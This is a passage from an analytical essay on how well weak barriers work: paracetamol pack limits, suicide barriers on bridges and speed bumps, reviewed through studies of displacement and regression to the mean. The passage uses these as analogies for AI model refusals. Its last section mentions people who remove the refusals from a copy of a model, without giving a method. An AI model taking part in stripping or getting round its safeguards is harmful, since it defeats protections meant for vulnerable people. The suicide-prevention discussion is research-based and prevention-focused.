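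That figure is lower than the one from Hawton and colleagues' own adjustment, which changed the estimate very little. Their regression removes only the part of the fall that the past relationship between the two series predicts, and that relationship may have been weak. The lower figure may also be too low. *Six-Year Follow-Up of Impact of Co-proxamol Withdrawal in England and Wales* (Hawton, Bergen and colleagues, 2012) describes how regulators withdrew co-proxamol, a prescription painkiller that combined paracetamol with another drug, between 2005 and 2007. If the other-drugs series included co-proxamol deaths, part of its 25 per cent fall came from that separate restriction, and the series overstates how far paracetamol deaths would have fallen without the pack limits.

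### Scotland

The same rules applied in Scotland, where researchers have not found the same benefit. *Paracetamol-related deaths in Scotland, 1994–2000* (Sheen, Dillon and colleagues, 2002) found no significant difference in deaths before and after the change. *Legislation Restricting Paracetamol Sales and Patterns of Self-Harm and Death* (Bateman and Gorman, 2006) concluded that the rules had not reduced deaths, and that both deaths and paracetamol's share of overdoses appeared to have risen.

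Scotland has about a tenth of the population of England and Wales, so the effect that Hawton and colleagues estimate would mean about seven fewer deaths a year there. Sheen and colleagues had only two years of data after the change and could easily have missed an effect that small. Bateman and Gorman also report that co-proxamol caused most of the deaths associated with paracetamol. The pack limits did not apply to that drug, so the total number of these deaths is weak evidence of whether the limits worked.

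Paracetamol's share of poisoning deaths in Scottish hospitals rose by about 35 per cent (confidence interval 8 to 64 per cent). This makes a 43 per cent fall in paracetamol deaths in Scotland hard to believe, but it does not show that the rules made matters worse, because a share can also rise when deaths from other poisons fall. If the rules worked by leaving less paracetamol in people's homes, they should have worked in Glasgow as well as in Manchester, and nobody has given a good explanation of why they would not.

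### Shops that ignored the limits

Weak enforcement may be one reason for a small effect. Buckley and Gunnell cite a London study from three years after the change, in which 46 per cent of people who came to hospital with an overdose had bought paracetamol in a way that violated the spirit of the rules. They think changes like this achieve much less than expected if nobody can enforce them.

Shops appeared to comply better in the Oxford interviews. Ten of the 60 patients had tried to buy more than the recommended limit in one transaction, and six had failed. Gunnell and colleagues judged that sellers were following the guidance reasonably well. But all of these patients had obtained enough for a larger overdose, so the sample leaves out anyone whom a refusal stopped from doing so.

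Some online sellers ignore the limit. *Marketplace sellers breaking the law on the sale of painkillers*, Walsh's report for the consumer organisation Which?, describes test purchases from independent sellers on two websites. Several supplied more than the law allows in one transaction, although one sent only half the order and another cancelled it. Such a seller lowers *f* for every customer, whereas a customer who visits a second high-street shop gets round the limit only for themselves. These online sales are therefore the closest this case comes to a shared bypass, but no one has measured how many overdoses involve them.

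### Tighter and looser rules elsewhere

If smaller packs save lives, countries with stricter limits should have fewer deaths from paracetamol. Brand and colleagues note that Britain allows the largest packs of any European country that limits pack size. Denmark also limits packs, and Sweden has stopped supermarkets from selling the tablets, but Ireland is the closest comparison. According to *Impact of different pack sizes of paracetamol*, Ireland's rules date from October 2001. They set the maximum pack size a quarter below Britain's and allow only one pack per transaction.

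Gunnell and colleagues compared 4,858 non-fatal overdoses at six English hospitals with 3,509 across Ireland between 2002 and 2007. They found no significant difference in the typical size of an overdose. They also report that people in Ireland used more packs, but they calculated this by dividing the number of tablets by the local pack size and did not ask how many packs anyone had bought. Because Irish packs are smaller, similar overdoses were bound to come out as more packs there, so the result does not show that people made extra trips to the shops.

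The amounts people took in each country clustered at whole packs and multiples of them, so packaging seems to influence behaviour somewhat. But the comparison gives little reason to think a modest further cut would help. It is less informative about the original British change, because it has no figures from before either country's rules and does not cover deaths.

Norway loosened its rules by letting shops other than pharmacies sell paracetamol. National sales rose by 26 per cent, but *A one-year observational study of all hospitalized and fatal acute poisonings* found no significant change in the rate of hospital treatment for paracetamol poisoning in Oslo. Norway kept a limit on pack size, so people could buy paracetamol in more places but not in larger packs. If the risk depends on how much people keep at home, extra outlets may make little difference, although the study covers only one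 city.

Among other restrictions, Australia moved one form of paracetamol behind the pharmacy counter in June 2020, so that customers had to speak to a pharmacist before buying it. InSight+ (2023) reports an analysis of calls to a New South Wales poisons centre by Rose Cairns, Firouzeh Noghrehchi and Nicholas Buckley, who found no significant change in overdoses of that form over the next two years. Reports of overdoses involving other over-the-counter painkillers increased. The change came in the first months of the pandemic, which makes the result harder to interpret, but this small obstacle at the point of sale had no visible benefit.

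Australia also cut pack sizes in February 2025. The TGA, the country's medicines regulator, halved the largest pack that pharmacies can sell without a pharmacist's supervision. Whitehead (2025), in *Paracetamol restrictions updated as self-harm levels remain high in women*, reports that packs in other shops also became smaller and that the regulator encouraged, but did not require, retailers to sell one at a time. The change closely resembles the British one. Without measuring its effects, *A comprehensive overview of paracetamol poisoning admissions and long-term outcomes*, a study of hospital admissions in New South Wales, supports smaller packs as a way to limit impulsive overdoses and suggests that the recent measures may also make large accidental overdoses less likely. It does not expect smaller packs to stop people from overdosing again.

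### How far the case supports the weak-barrier claim

Ordinary people could get round the pack limits, as some of the Oxford patients did. It is harder to show that total harm fell, because Hawton and colleagues could not estimate how many people had switched to other methods. Their estimate of 17 fewer deaths a quarter amounts to 68 a year, while Morgan and colleagues' figures imply about 3,650 suicides a year by methods other than drugs. Even if all 68 people had died by another method, the increase would have been less than 2 per cent, which is too small to detect.

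Some evidence suggests that substitution was limited. Total suicides fell gradually after 1998, and the 2004 study found more overdoses of another painkiller but little or no effect on deaths. People survived paracetamol overdoses more often, but the number of these overdoses seems to have held steady in the longer run, which suggests that most people were not switching from paracetamol to something else.

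The rules probably prevented some deaths. Paracetamol deaths fell more than deaths from other drugs over eleven years, and large overdoses became less common. But the Scottish results and the antidepressant comparison are good reasons to doubt the full 43 per cent. *Pack size and paracetamol overdose* (2014), a commentary on the research of the previous sixteen years, describes the effects as small, and Buckley and Gunnell, who defend the rules, call the changes "far more modest than hoped". An estimate of a few hundred deaths prevented in England and Wales over the period seems more defensible than 765, though it is possible that the rules prevented none.

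This is moderate but conditional support for the weak-barrier claim. The limit seems to have worked mainly by reducing what ordinary shoppers kept at home, long before anyone was in a crisis. Most of the people it may have saved never had to decide whether to go to a second shop. There is much less evidence that the limit made a difference for people who set out to buy paracetamol for an overdose.

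## Barriers on bridges

Britain's limit on paracetamol sales applied to every shop in the country, whereas a barrier on a bridge protects only one place. The barrier is usually very hard to get past, but anyone can go to another place.

Its value therefore depends on displacement. Suppose a barrier prevents *d* deaths a year at a bridge, and a share *s* of the people it stops go on to die at another place or by another method:

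net deaths prevented = *d* × (1 − *s*)

Researchers can measure *d* fairly easily, because coroners record where people die. Measuring *s* is much harder, because the displaced deaths would be spread over other bridges, other kinds of place and other methods, among a far larger number of deaths unrelated to the barrier.

### The Golden Gate Bridge

In 1978 the psychologist Richard Seiden reported that only a small minority of people stopped from jumping off San Francisco's Golden Gate Bridge had later died by suicide. He followed 515 people who had been restrained there between the bridge's opening in 1937 and 1971, and compared them with 184 people who had received emergency hospital treatment in 1956 and 1957 after attempting suicide in other ways. He was testing the argument, made by opponents of a barrier on the bridge, that people would go somewhere else.

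This is good evidence that most people who are stopped once do not later die by suicide. It is weaker evidence about barriers, because people who were stopped may differ from people who were not. Someone who hesitates or is visibly distressed gives a passer-by or a police officer time to step in. The most determined people may be missing from the sample because they died before anyone noticed them. The comparison group doesn't solve this problem, since everyone in it had also survived.

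Whoever intervened with the people in Seiden's sample may also have talked to them or got them into treatment, which a fence doesn't do. His result therefore probably underestimates *s* for a barrier, though nobody can tell from it by how much.

Workers finished a net along the full length of the Golden Gate Bridge at the start of 2024, at a cost of about $224 million. According to the Bridge District's *Suicide Deterrent Net*, confirmed suicides averaged 30 a year over the previous two decades and fell to eight in 2024. *Golden Gate Bridge deaths by suicide down 87%* (Rodríguez, 2026) gives the District's figure for 2025 as four. The Spokesman-Review reported that none of those four deaths occurred in the last seven months of the year, and that one death occurred early in 2026.

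The drop in deaths from 30 a year to eight and then four is far too large to be chance. More interventions by the District's staff can't explain it, because staff intervened 132 times in 2024, compared with up to 200 times in a typical year before the net. Fewer people in crisis seem to be coming to the bridge. They may be staying at home and recovering, or they may be going elsewhere. The District counts only what happens at its own bridge, so its figures measure *d* but not *s*.

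### Toronto's two answers

Toronto finished a barrier on the Bloor Street Viaduct in 2003. In *Effect of a barrier at Bloor Street Viaduct on suicide rates*, Sinyor and Levitt (2010) compared the nine years from 1993 to 2001 with the four years from July 2003. Deaths at the viaduct fell from 9.3 a year to zero. Citywide, however, deaths by jumping went from 56.4 a year to 56.6, according to the University of Bristol's report of the study's figures. Deaths at other bridges rose by a statistically significant amount. Sinyor and Levitt concluded that a barrier might not reduce deaths by jumping where there are similar bridges nearby.

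Toronto's overall suicide rate fell and the number of deaths by jumping stayed the same (Medical Xpress, 2010), although people often cite this study as one in which the city's suicide total did not fall. The overall fall must have come from other methods, which the barrier could hardly have reduced.

Seven years later, *Did the suicide barrier work after all?* (Sinyor, Schaffer and colleagues, 2017) repeated the analysis with data from the eleven years before the barrier and the eleven years after, covering 5,403 suicides. The table gives the yearly averages, adjusted for the city's population growth.

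| Toronto, suicides a year | 1993–2003 | 2004–2014 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloor Street Viaduct | 9.0 | 0.1 | −8.9 |
| Other bridges | 9.6 | 10.0 | +0.4 |
| Buildings | 38.1 | 41.2 | +3.1 |
| All deaths by jumping | 57.0 | 51.3 | −5.7 |
| All other methods | 190.8 | 160.4 | −30.4 |
| All suicides | 247.8 | 211.7 | −36.1 |

In eleven years, one person got past the barrier and died. Deaths at other bridges rose at first, but the rise did not last. At the nearest comparable bridge, deaths rose while the city was building the barrier and for two years afterwards, then returned to their earlier level.

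Taken at face value, the table suggests that 5.7 of the 8.9 deaths prevented each year, or about 64 per cent, were not replaced by deaths from jumping elsewhere. But the fall in all deaths by jumping was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07), and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of about eleven deaths a year to a rise of less than one. That range includes no displacement, which would have produced a fall of 8.9, and just includes complete displacement, which would have produced no fall. The paper's abstract states without qualification that deaths by jumping declined, which is a stronger claim than this result supports.

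The fall in total suicides is also weak evidence. It was four times as large as the number of deaths prevented at the viaduct, so at least three-quarters of it had some other cause. The researchers mention the city's changing population as one possible cause.

The researchers attribute the difference between their two studies mainly to press coverage. Between 1998 and 2003, the newspapers and other outlets they checked ran 207 articles about suicide and the viaduct. Nearly half mentioned the barrier's cost, and about a quarter were negative about it, some claiming that people would find another way. In years after heavier coverage of suicide at the viaduct, more people died by suicide at bridges. The researchers think this publicity caused a temporary rise at other bridges, which hid the barrier's benefit in the first four years.

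This is plausible, since other research has linked reporting on suicide to further deaths, but the researchers' results only partly support it. Each extra article was associated with 1.1 per cent more deaths at bridges the following year and 0.6 per cent fewer at buildings. At about 35 articles a year, roughly the average for the period, that would mean about nine more deaths at bridges and seven fewer at buildings. The coverage seems to have affected where people died more than how many died, and the researchers found no significant link with total deaths by jumping or with all suicides. Articles that criticised the barrier had no significant effect either.

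Two other explanations are possible. Some people may have gone to other bridges at first, with fewer doing so over time, or the earlier result may have been partly chance. If yearly deaths vary only at random, the difference in Toronto's average yearly jumping deaths between a nine-year period and a four-year period has a margin of error of about nine deaths in either direction, which is almost exactly the number the barrier was preventing each year.

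### How large an effect a city's total can reveal

Suppose that a barrier prevents nine deaths a year in a city with 250 suicides a year, and that nobody it stops dies in any other way. The city's total falls to 241, a drop of 3.6 per cent. Even if nothing else changes, the total will vary from year to year by chance. For independent events such as these, the standard deviation is about the square root of the average:

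√250 ≈ 16 deaths, or 6.3 per cent of the total

An ordinary year can therefore easily differ from the average by more than the barrier's whole effect. Averaging over several years reduces the noise, but slowly. If researchers compare *n* years before the barrier with *n* years after it, the standard error of the change is:

standard error = √((250 + 241) ÷ *n*)

With eleven years of data before the barrier and eleven after, this is 6.7 deaths, and a change has to be about twice the standard error to be statistically significant. The next table gives a study's power, which is the chance that it would detect the barrier's effect at the usual 5 per cent level. The table assumes no displacement, only chance variation, and 57 deaths by jumping a year, as in Toronto.

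| What the researchers count | Before | After | Fall | Power, 4 years each side | Power, 11 years each side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All suicides in the city | 250 | 241 | 3.6% | 13% | 27% |
| All deaths by jumping in the city | 57 | 48 | 16% | 42% | 83% |

So even if a barrier worked perfectly, with no displacement, nearly three out of four eleven-year studies would find no statistically significant fall in the city's total suicides. Researchers would need about 48 years of data from before the barrier and another 48 from after it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect. Detection is harder in practice because the economy, medical treatment and the make-up of the population all change over that time, as the unexplained fall in Toronto shows.

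A finding of "no significant change in the total" is only weak evidence of displacement. On the same figures, an eleven-year study would find no significant change 95 per cent of the time if everyone the barrier stopped died elsewhere, and 73 per cent of the time if nobody did. The finding is therefore only 1.3 times as likely under complete displacement as under none. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should raise the probability of complete displacement from 50 per cent to about 57 per cent, or to about 52 per cent if the same finding came from a four-year study.

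In 2010, Medical Xpress reported that no study had yet found a statistically significant fall in an area's overall suicide rate after a barrier went up. Given these numbers, we would expect studies to find no significant fall whether or not barriers save lives.

Researchers can more easily tell whether people moved to other sites when one site accounts for a large share of the deaths. Before Melbourne put a barrier on its West Gate Bridge, about 40 per cent of deaths by jumping in the state of Victoria happened there. Dwyer, Spittal and colleagues (2023), in *Structural intervention at one bridge decreases the overall jumping suicide rate*, found that the rate fell across the state after the barrier went up. If most people had moved to other bridges or buildings, the rate should have fallen little or not at all. However, it does not include anyone who switched to a different method.

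### Taking a barrier away and putting it back

Before-and-after studies of barriers can mislead because something else may have changed at the same time, and because cities tend to build barriers after several years with many suicides, when deaths would probably have fallen anyway. Auckland, New Zealand, unintentionally provided a better test. According to RNZ's *Bridge barrier removal resulted in deaths, says study* (2009), Grafton Bridge had had barriers since 1937, and workers removed them in 1996 for aesthetic reasons at the city council's request. The council installed new ones in 2003 after deaths had risen.

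Annette Beautrais and colleagues compared the three periods in *Removing bridge barriers stimulates suicides* (2009). A review by Georgina Cox and colleagues, *Interventions to reduce suicides at suicide hotspots* (2013), gives the counts:

| Grafton Bridge | Barrier | Suicides | Suicides a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991–1995 | Old barriers | 5 | 1.0 |
| 1997–2002 | None | 19 | 3.2 |
| 2003–2006 | New, improved barriers | 0 | 0 |

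This is a reversal design, in which researchers observe what happens when a measure stops and then starts again. A gradual trend in suicide could explain a rise or a fall, but it could explain both only if it changed direction around the time the barriers were put back. The council removed the barriers for a reason unrelated to the number of deaths, so the rise cannot be a return to normal after a period of unusually few deaths. The council put them back because of the deaths, so the later fall could be a return to normal after a period of unusually many. Even so, if the rate of 1997 to 2002 had continued, the chance of no deaths from 2003 to 2006 would have been well under one in a thousand.

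Beautrais and colleagues describe a fivefold increase in deaths after the barrier was removed, but the counts in the table give about a threefold increase. Either way, this is the strongest evidence available that a barrier reduces deaths at a bridge.

The Auckland case is much less informative about what happened away from the bridge. Cox and colleagues record no change in Auckland's overall number of suicides by jumping. But removing the barriers added only about two deaths a year at the bridge, so an effect on the city's total would be even harder to detect than in Toronto. RNZ also reports the researchers' estimate that the removal may have led to 14 preventable deaths. That figure is the difference between the 19 deaths at the bridge after the removal and the 5 before it, and it is right only if none of the 14 people would have died somewhere else had the old barriers stayed up.

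### Combining the studies

A single bridge may have too few deaths to settle the question, but studies of several sites can be pooled. Jane Pirkis and colleagues pooled nine studies in *The effectiveness of structural interventions at suicide hotspots* (2013). Deaths by jumping fell by 86 per cent at the sites with new barriers or nets and rose by 44 per cent at nearby sites, for a net fall of 28 per cent. On these figures, displacement offset some of the reduction, but far from all of it.

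The group's later review, *Interventions to reduce suicides at suicide hotspots* (2015), has the same main title as the one by Cox and colleagues. It covered 18 studies of barriers and other measures, such as helpline signs and patrols, and added to the evidence that restricting access prevents deaths at the sites themselves. Several of the same researchers later examined displacement again with more data. *Impact of interventions at frequently used suicide locations on occurrence of suicides* (Too, Shin and colleagues, 2025) pooled 16 studies of restricted access, most of them about bridges. It reports incidence rate ratios, which divide the rate of deaths after a measure by the rate before it, so 1 means no change. The table gives its results for studies in which restricting access was the only measure.

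| Deaths counted | Rate ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| At the site itself | 0.09 | 0.04 to 0.21 |
| Nearby sites of the same type | 0.99 | 0.72 to 1.38 |
| More distant sites of the same type | 0.99 | 0.76 to 1.29 |
| Sites of another or unspecified type | 1.19 | 0.90 to 1.58 |
| All deaths by the same method | 0.77 | 0.65 to 0.92 |
| Deaths by other methods | 1.04 | 0.90 to 1.22 |
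| All suicides | 0.97 | 0.83 to 1.14 |

The overall estimate no longer shows a 44 per cent rise at nearby sites. Too and colleagues explain that the rise came mostly from the first four years of Toronto data, which the longer Toronto study has replaced.

The researchers conclude that the displacement argument is "likely to be false". The evidence against complete displacement to other sites is fairly good. If everyone had moved to another site and used the same method, deaths by that method would not have changed. But they fell by 23 per cent, with a confidence interval that stays below 1. The main weakness is that the researchers could not adjust for changes in population or for existing trends. If suicide by that method was already declining in some of these places, barriers did not cause all of the fall.

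Their evidence does not rule out substantial partial displacement. The 19 per cent rise at sites of another or unspecified type is not statistically significant, but it could still matter because those sites had many more deaths to begin with. Across the studies, restricting access prevented about four deaths a year at each protected site. The other sites averaged about twelve deaths a year, so a 19 per cent rise there would be about 2.3 deaths, more than half the benefit. At the top of the confidence interval, the rise would be about seven deaths and would cancel the benefit. This comparison is rough because the two averages come from different sets of studies.

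The figure for all suicides cannot settle this either. An earlier study by some of the same researchers found that frequently used locations accounted for about 1 per cent of Australian suicides. Even if barriers had prevented all of those deaths, the national total would have fallen by only about 1 per cent, which is too small a change to detect when the confidence interval runs from a 17 per cent fall to a 14 per cent rise.

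Too and colleagues suggest two reasons why many people would not go elsewhere. They may not know of another site, or the place may have mattered to them personally. In Australia, more than 70 per cent of those who died at frequently used locations lived over five kilometres away, which fits the idea that they had gone to a specific place. But it also means that distance did not deter them, and people who are willing to travel can reach more alternatives.

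### Barriers with gaps

Most of these barriers were so hard to get past that the only practical way around them was to go elsewhere, but a few were weaker. At Grafton Bridge, five people died in five years while the old barriers were in place. The death rate was about three times as high without them, which suggests that barriers some people could get past were preventing roughly two-thirds of the deaths that would otherwise have occurred there.

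Bristol's Clifton Suspension Bridge is a similar case. According to *Effect of barriers on the Clifton suspension bridge*, engineers fenced only part of it in 1998, for architectural reasons. Suicides there fell by half, even though people could have got round the barrier without leaving the bridge. Cox and colleagues give the number as 8.2 a year before the fencing and 4.0 a year afterwards.

These two cases support the weak-barrier claim more directly than the Golden Gate net or the viaduct does. The support is still incomplete, because the claim requires a fall in total harm, which researchers can rarely measure for a single bridge. Each person who got past these barriers also left them in place for everyone else. But if the Toronto researchers are right about press coverage, a bypass can become partly shared even with bridges, because news reports can tell many people at once about places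 they would not otherwise have thought of.

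## Speed bumps

People who call a weak safeguard "a speed bump" mean that it delays someone only briefly. Real speed bumps, unlike bridge barriers, do let everyone through, but they also prevent injuries. The better studies find that bumps and similar measures cut injuries on the treated streets by between about 10 per cent and more than 40 per cent.

### How a bump slows traffic

Engineers usually call a speed bump a speed hump. *Vision zero*, a guide to road safety measures, describes it as a raised section of road about 12 feet long and up to 4 inches high, usually running from kerb to kerb. It jolts cars more the faster they cross. A driver barely notices it at a crawl, but crossing at 40 mph is unpleasant and may damage the car.

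In the earlier model, the friction *f* was fixed. At a speed bump it rises with speed, so drivers choose how much of it to face. They also gain little from going fast. Over 100 metres, driving at 30 mph instead of 20 saves less than four seconds, so a fairly mild jolt can make speeding not worth it.

Small reductions in speed matter a lot for the safety of people in the road. Mountain, Hirst and Maher (2005) note in *Are speed enforcement cameras more effective than other speed management measures?* that a car typically needs 23 metres to stop from 30 mph and 36 metres from 40 mph, and that it hits with 78 per cent more energy at the higher speed. *Investigating the impact of a 20 miles per hour speed limit intervention*, a study of Belfast, puts a pedestrian's risk of dying at 10 per cent when hit by a vehicle at 24 mph and 50 per cent at 41 mph.

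The Belfast study also distinguishes 20 mph zones, which have physical measures such as bumps, from 20 mph limits, which do not. *Effect of 20 mph traffic speed zones on road injuries in London* (Grundy, Steinbach and colleagues, 2009) cites limited evidence that zones reduced average speeds by 9 mph, to 17 mph. *Evaluating the citywide Edinburgh 20mph speed limit intervention effects on traffic speed* found that average speeds fell by only 1.34 mph (95 per cent confidence interval 0.95 to 1.72) when Edinburgh introduced limits. Edinburgh's traffic was slightly slower to begin with, at 23 to 24 mph, but that explains little of the difference.

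### Regression to the mean

Councils tend to build speed bumps on streets that have recently had many crashes, just as cities tend to build bridge barriers after years with many deaths. Part of any later decrease in crashes or deaths is then regression to the mean, the tendency for an unusually high count to be followed by one closer to the average.

Suppose a city has 1,000 identical streets, each averaging two crashes every three years. By chance, about 53 will have five or more crashes in a given three years, averaging 5.4 per street. If the council puts bumps on those 53 streets and the bumps have no effect, crashes there will still fall to about two per street in the next three years. A simple before-and-after comparison would show a 63 per cent reduction.

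Real streets differ in how dangerous they are, so the error is usually smaller than this, but a significance test does not remove it. *Evaluating the effectiveness of speed humps and rumble strips*, a study of Addis Ababa, compared pedestrian collisions in the three years before and after installation and found a statistically significant fall. The test can show that the fall was larger than ordinary variation on a typical street. But if the city chose these streets because of their recent crashes, some of the fall would have happened anyway.

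Mountain and colleagues dealt with the problem by estimating how many crashes each site would normally have had. They combined the number recorded before the scheme with a prediction based on the type of road, its length, its junctions and its traffic:

expected crashes = α × predicted + (1 − α) × recorded

α = 1 ÷ (1 + predicted ÷ *K*)

*K* reflects how closely real sites follow the prediction, and was 1.9 for one common type of road. If the prediction for such a road is three crashes and the police recorded eight, α is 0.39 and the expected number is 6.1. Suppose crashes then fall to four over an equal period. The raw fall is 50 per cent, but regression to the mean accounts for about 24 points of that, leaving 26 points that the bump may have caused.

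Mountain and colleagues applied this method to about 150 schemes on 30 mph roads in Great Britain. The table gives their results for the 39 schemes with humps or other raised features. Some of these schemes also narrowed the road or added bends. Small discrepancies come from rounding.

| Part of the change | All injury accidents | Fatal and serious accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded change | −49% | −57% |
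| Regression to the mean | −6% | −16% |
| National trend | +1% | −5% |
| Slower traffic and other changes in driving | −38% | −30% |
| Less traffic | −6% | −5% |
| Total effect of the scheme | −44% | −35% |

The total effect of speed bumps was a reduction of 34 to 54 per cent in all injury accidents and 18 to 54 per cent in fatal and serious ones (95 per cent confidence intervals). Regression to the mean accounts for more than a quarter of the recorded fall in fatal and serious accidents. These are so rare that a few unlucky years can make a street look much more dangerous than it is. Speed cameras reduced injury accidents by 22 per cent.

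### London's 20 mph zones

Grundy and colleagues had far more data. They matched police records of about 900,000 casualties between 1986 and 2006 to stretches of road, and had usable dates for 385 of the 399 zones that London introduced between 1991 and 2007. These zones typically had a bump, a raised junction or an artificial bend every 100 metres. They compared casualties on each stretch with earlier casualties there, allowing for the citywide decline.

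Casualties in the zones fell by 41.9 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 36.0 to 47.8), and the number of people killed or seriously injured fell by 46.3 per cent (38.6 to 54.1). To check for regression to the mean, the researchers repeated the analysis without data from the three, four or five years before each zone opened, since any chance rise in casualties that prompted the council to act would probably fall in those years. The estimated benefit stayed about the same or grew slightly.

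The headline figure is less reliable for newer zones. When Grundy and colleagues used only the years from 2000 to 2006, casualties fell by 22.7 per cent (15.3 to 30.1 per cent), with almost no effect for cyclists. They used this lower figure to estimate that the zones were preventing 203 casualties a year. London had 31,202 casualties in 2005–06, so the zones were reducing that total by less than 1 per cent. The zones' coverage was low because most collisions happen on main roads, where such zones are unsuitable.

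A later analysis, Li and Graham's *Quantifying the causal effects of 20 mph zones on road casualties* (2016), found smaller effects. Li and Graham thought earlier studies had paid too little attention to whether the comparison roads were like those in the zones. They compared 234 zones that opened between 2002 and 2007 with untreated areas of London. They used past casualties, deprivation, population, land use and road layout to estimate how likely each area was to get a zone, and kept the 1,415 of 2,844 untreated areas that were most similar to the zones. They also modelled the number of casualties directly. Combining the two models gives a sound estimate if either is right, as long as neither leaves out an important factor.

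Deaths and serious injuries fell by about 24 per cent, slight injuries by 10 per cent and pedestrian casualties by 21 per cent. The effect for cyclists was again not significant. The fall in deaths and serious injuries is close to the 28.4 per cent that Grundy and colleagues found for 2000 to 2006, so a reduction of about a quarter seems a fair estimate for the newer zones.

Research by London's transport authority, which also funded Grundy and colleagues' study, gives a similar figure. ETSC's *20mph limits in London linked to sharp fall in road injuries* (2025) reports that this research covered 157 schemes from 1989 to 2013, some of them speed limits without physical measures. Collisions fell by 35 per cent, compared with 12 per cent on all borough roads, which implies that the schemes reduced collisions by about 26 per cent. This comparison removes only the general trend, so the estimate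 is still too high if councils chose roads with bad recent records.

### Pooled studies of traffic calming

Traffic calming means slowing or diverting traffic with bumps, narrowed roads, closed streets and other changes. Elvik (2001), in *Area-wide urban traffic calming schemes*, pooled 33 studies of schemes covering whole neighbourhoods. Injury accidents fell by about 15 per cent overall, by 25 per cent on residential streets and by 10 per cent on main roads. BestBETs' evidence summary, *Can traffic calming measures achieve the Children's Fund objective of reducing inequalities*, gives a confidence interval of 12 to 17 per cent for the overall figure.

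Elvik's abstract describes the results as robust to study design, but this is hard to reconcile with the figures BestBETs reports from the same paper. Studies with matched comparison areas found a 12 per cent reduction, compared with 36 per cent in simple before-and-after studies. Mountain and colleagues note that none of the 33 studies explicitly controlled for regression to the mean.

*Area-wide traffic calming for preventing traffic related injuries* (Bunn, Collier and colleagues, 2009), a Cochrane Collaboration review, included only studies with a comparison area. Twenty-two studies qualified, none of them randomised. Each rate ratio in the table is the change in the treated areas divided by the change in the comparison areas.

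| Outcome | Studies | Rate ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes causing injury or death | 18 | 0.85 | 0.75 to 0.96 |
| All crashes | 12 | 0.89 | 0.76 to 1.05 |
| Collisions between vehicles and pedestrians | 14 | 1.01 | 0.88 to 1.16 |
| Deaths | 9 | 0.79 | 0.23 to 2.68 |

The 15 per cent fall in injury crashes is an average of very different results, from a 64 per cent fall in Denmark to a 61 per cent rise in the German town of Buxtehude. The review also found no reduction in collisions with pedestrians, whom traffic calming is supposed to protect. Bunn and colleagues suggest that pedestrians hit by slower cars may still have less severe injuries.

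A comparison area corrects for regression to the mean only if it had an equally unlucky run of injuries beforehand. In five of the British studies, planners deliberately chose areas of average risk, so regression to the mean should have had little effect. Four of the five found no clear change in injuries, and the fifth, in Sheffield, found a fall of 31 per cent. Pooling the five gives a fall of about 7 per cent, which could easily be chance. But all the schemes in the review combined several measures, so this is weaker evidence about bumps than Mountain and colleagues' results.

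### Children in Oakland

The most often cited study of speed bumps and child safety, *A Matched Case–Control Study Evaluating the Effectiveness of Speed Humps* (Tester, Rutherford and colleagues, 2004), has a different design. It compared 100 children aged 14 or under who had been injured by vehicles within a quarter of a mile of home with 200 children of the same age and sex who had come to the same Oakland hospital for other reasons. The children hit by vehicles were less likely to live within a block of a bump, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Residential speed bumps help reduce the risk of injury to children* (2004).

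After adjustment for ethnicity, children who lived near a speed bump had about half the odds of being struck in their neighbourhood (odds ratio 0.47). The odds ratio for being struck in front of their own home was 0.40. *Vision zero* presents the 0.40 figure as a larger benefit for children than for people in general, but the study included only children.

*Bumps in Study on Speed Humps*, by the Georgia Public Policy Foundation, a think tank, objects that the researchers did not compare crashes on the same streets before and after the bumps were installed. That comparison would have been informative, but it would also have introduced regression to the mean, which the study's design largely avoids. If the city put bumps on its most dangerous streets, the study would tend to understate the bumps' benefit.

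Diversion is a more serious problem. If a bump sends traffic to the next street, it makes children near the bump safer and children on the next street less safe. Both changes lower the odds ratio, so the study could find a large benefit even if the total number of injured children stayed the same. Tester and colleagues' result is good evidence that children who live near a bump are safer, but weaker evidence that bumps prevent injuries overall.

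### Traffic that takes another street

Mountain and colleagues cite research in which traffic fell by about 25 per cent on roads with humps, so some drivers do avoid them. But crashes may not shift in the same proportion as traffic. In Mountain and colleagues' model for one common type of road, crashes rise with traffic to the power of 0.6, so doubling the traffic raises crashes by only about half. On that formula, if a quarter of a street's traffic moves to a road of the same length that is four times as busy, the second road gains just over half as many crashes as the first one loses, though the actual figure will depend on the roads.

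Several studies checked whether crashes had moved to surrounding roads. In one that Mountain and colleagues describe, accident rates rose in the areas around 17 of 40 schemes, with no significant change overall. If diverted traffic had no effect, roughly half of the areas would be expected to show a rise by chance. Elvik found a 10 per cent fall in accidents on main roads, which is also reassuring, although these schemes often improved the main roads to cope with extra traffic.

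The most detailed test of displacement comes from London. Casualties on roads within 150 metres of a zone fell by 8.0 per cent (confidence interval 4.4 to 11.5 per cent), which Grundy and colleagues take as evidence against displacement. Deaths on these roads rose by 21 per cent, but the confidence interval runs from a 10 per cent fall to a 52 per cent rise. Nearby roads had almost twelve times as many casualties as the zones in 2006, so even a 3 per cent rise there would have offset the 203 casualties that the zones prevented each year.

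For the same reason, the zones may not have caused all of the 8 per cent fall. If they did, they prevented more casualties outside their boundaries than inside. Some diffusion of benefits is plausible, because a driver who has just slowed down may stay slow for the next few streets. But a larger benefit outside the zones suggests that something else was making these parts of London safer. The researchers could not account for speed cameras, for example. If the same unmeasured change also lowered casualties inside the zones by 8 per cent, the zones' own effect would be a fall of about 37 per cent instead of 42.

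These results make it unlikely that diversion cancelled most of the benefit. They cannot rule out some displacement to roads more than 150 metres away, which the researchers used to estimate the general trend.

### Where the metaphor fails

A driver who crosses a speed bump slowly does what the engineers wanted, because the harm comes from the speed and not from the journey. An AI model's refusal prevents harm only if the person does not get the answer, so driving over a bump is not equivalent to getting past a refusal, as the metaphor assumes. A 20 mph sign is closer to what people mean by "a speed bump", because a driver can ignore it with no discomfort and only some risk of a fine. On that comparison, Edinburgh's fall of 1.34 mph is more relevant than London's fall of 9 mph.

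Most drivers intend no harm and only want to save a few seconds, so a small *f* is enough to change what they do. These drivers cause many of the injuries, whereas deliberate misuse of a model may be concentrated among people with much stronger motives. The traffic studies do not separate determined speeders from other drivers, so they cannot show how well speed bumps work on the determined ones.

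Drivers meet a speed bump on every trip, and crossing it at 40 mph is as unpleasant the hundredth time as the first, even if they know exactly where it is. By contrast, someone who has removed the refusals from a copy of a model does not face them again when using that copy.

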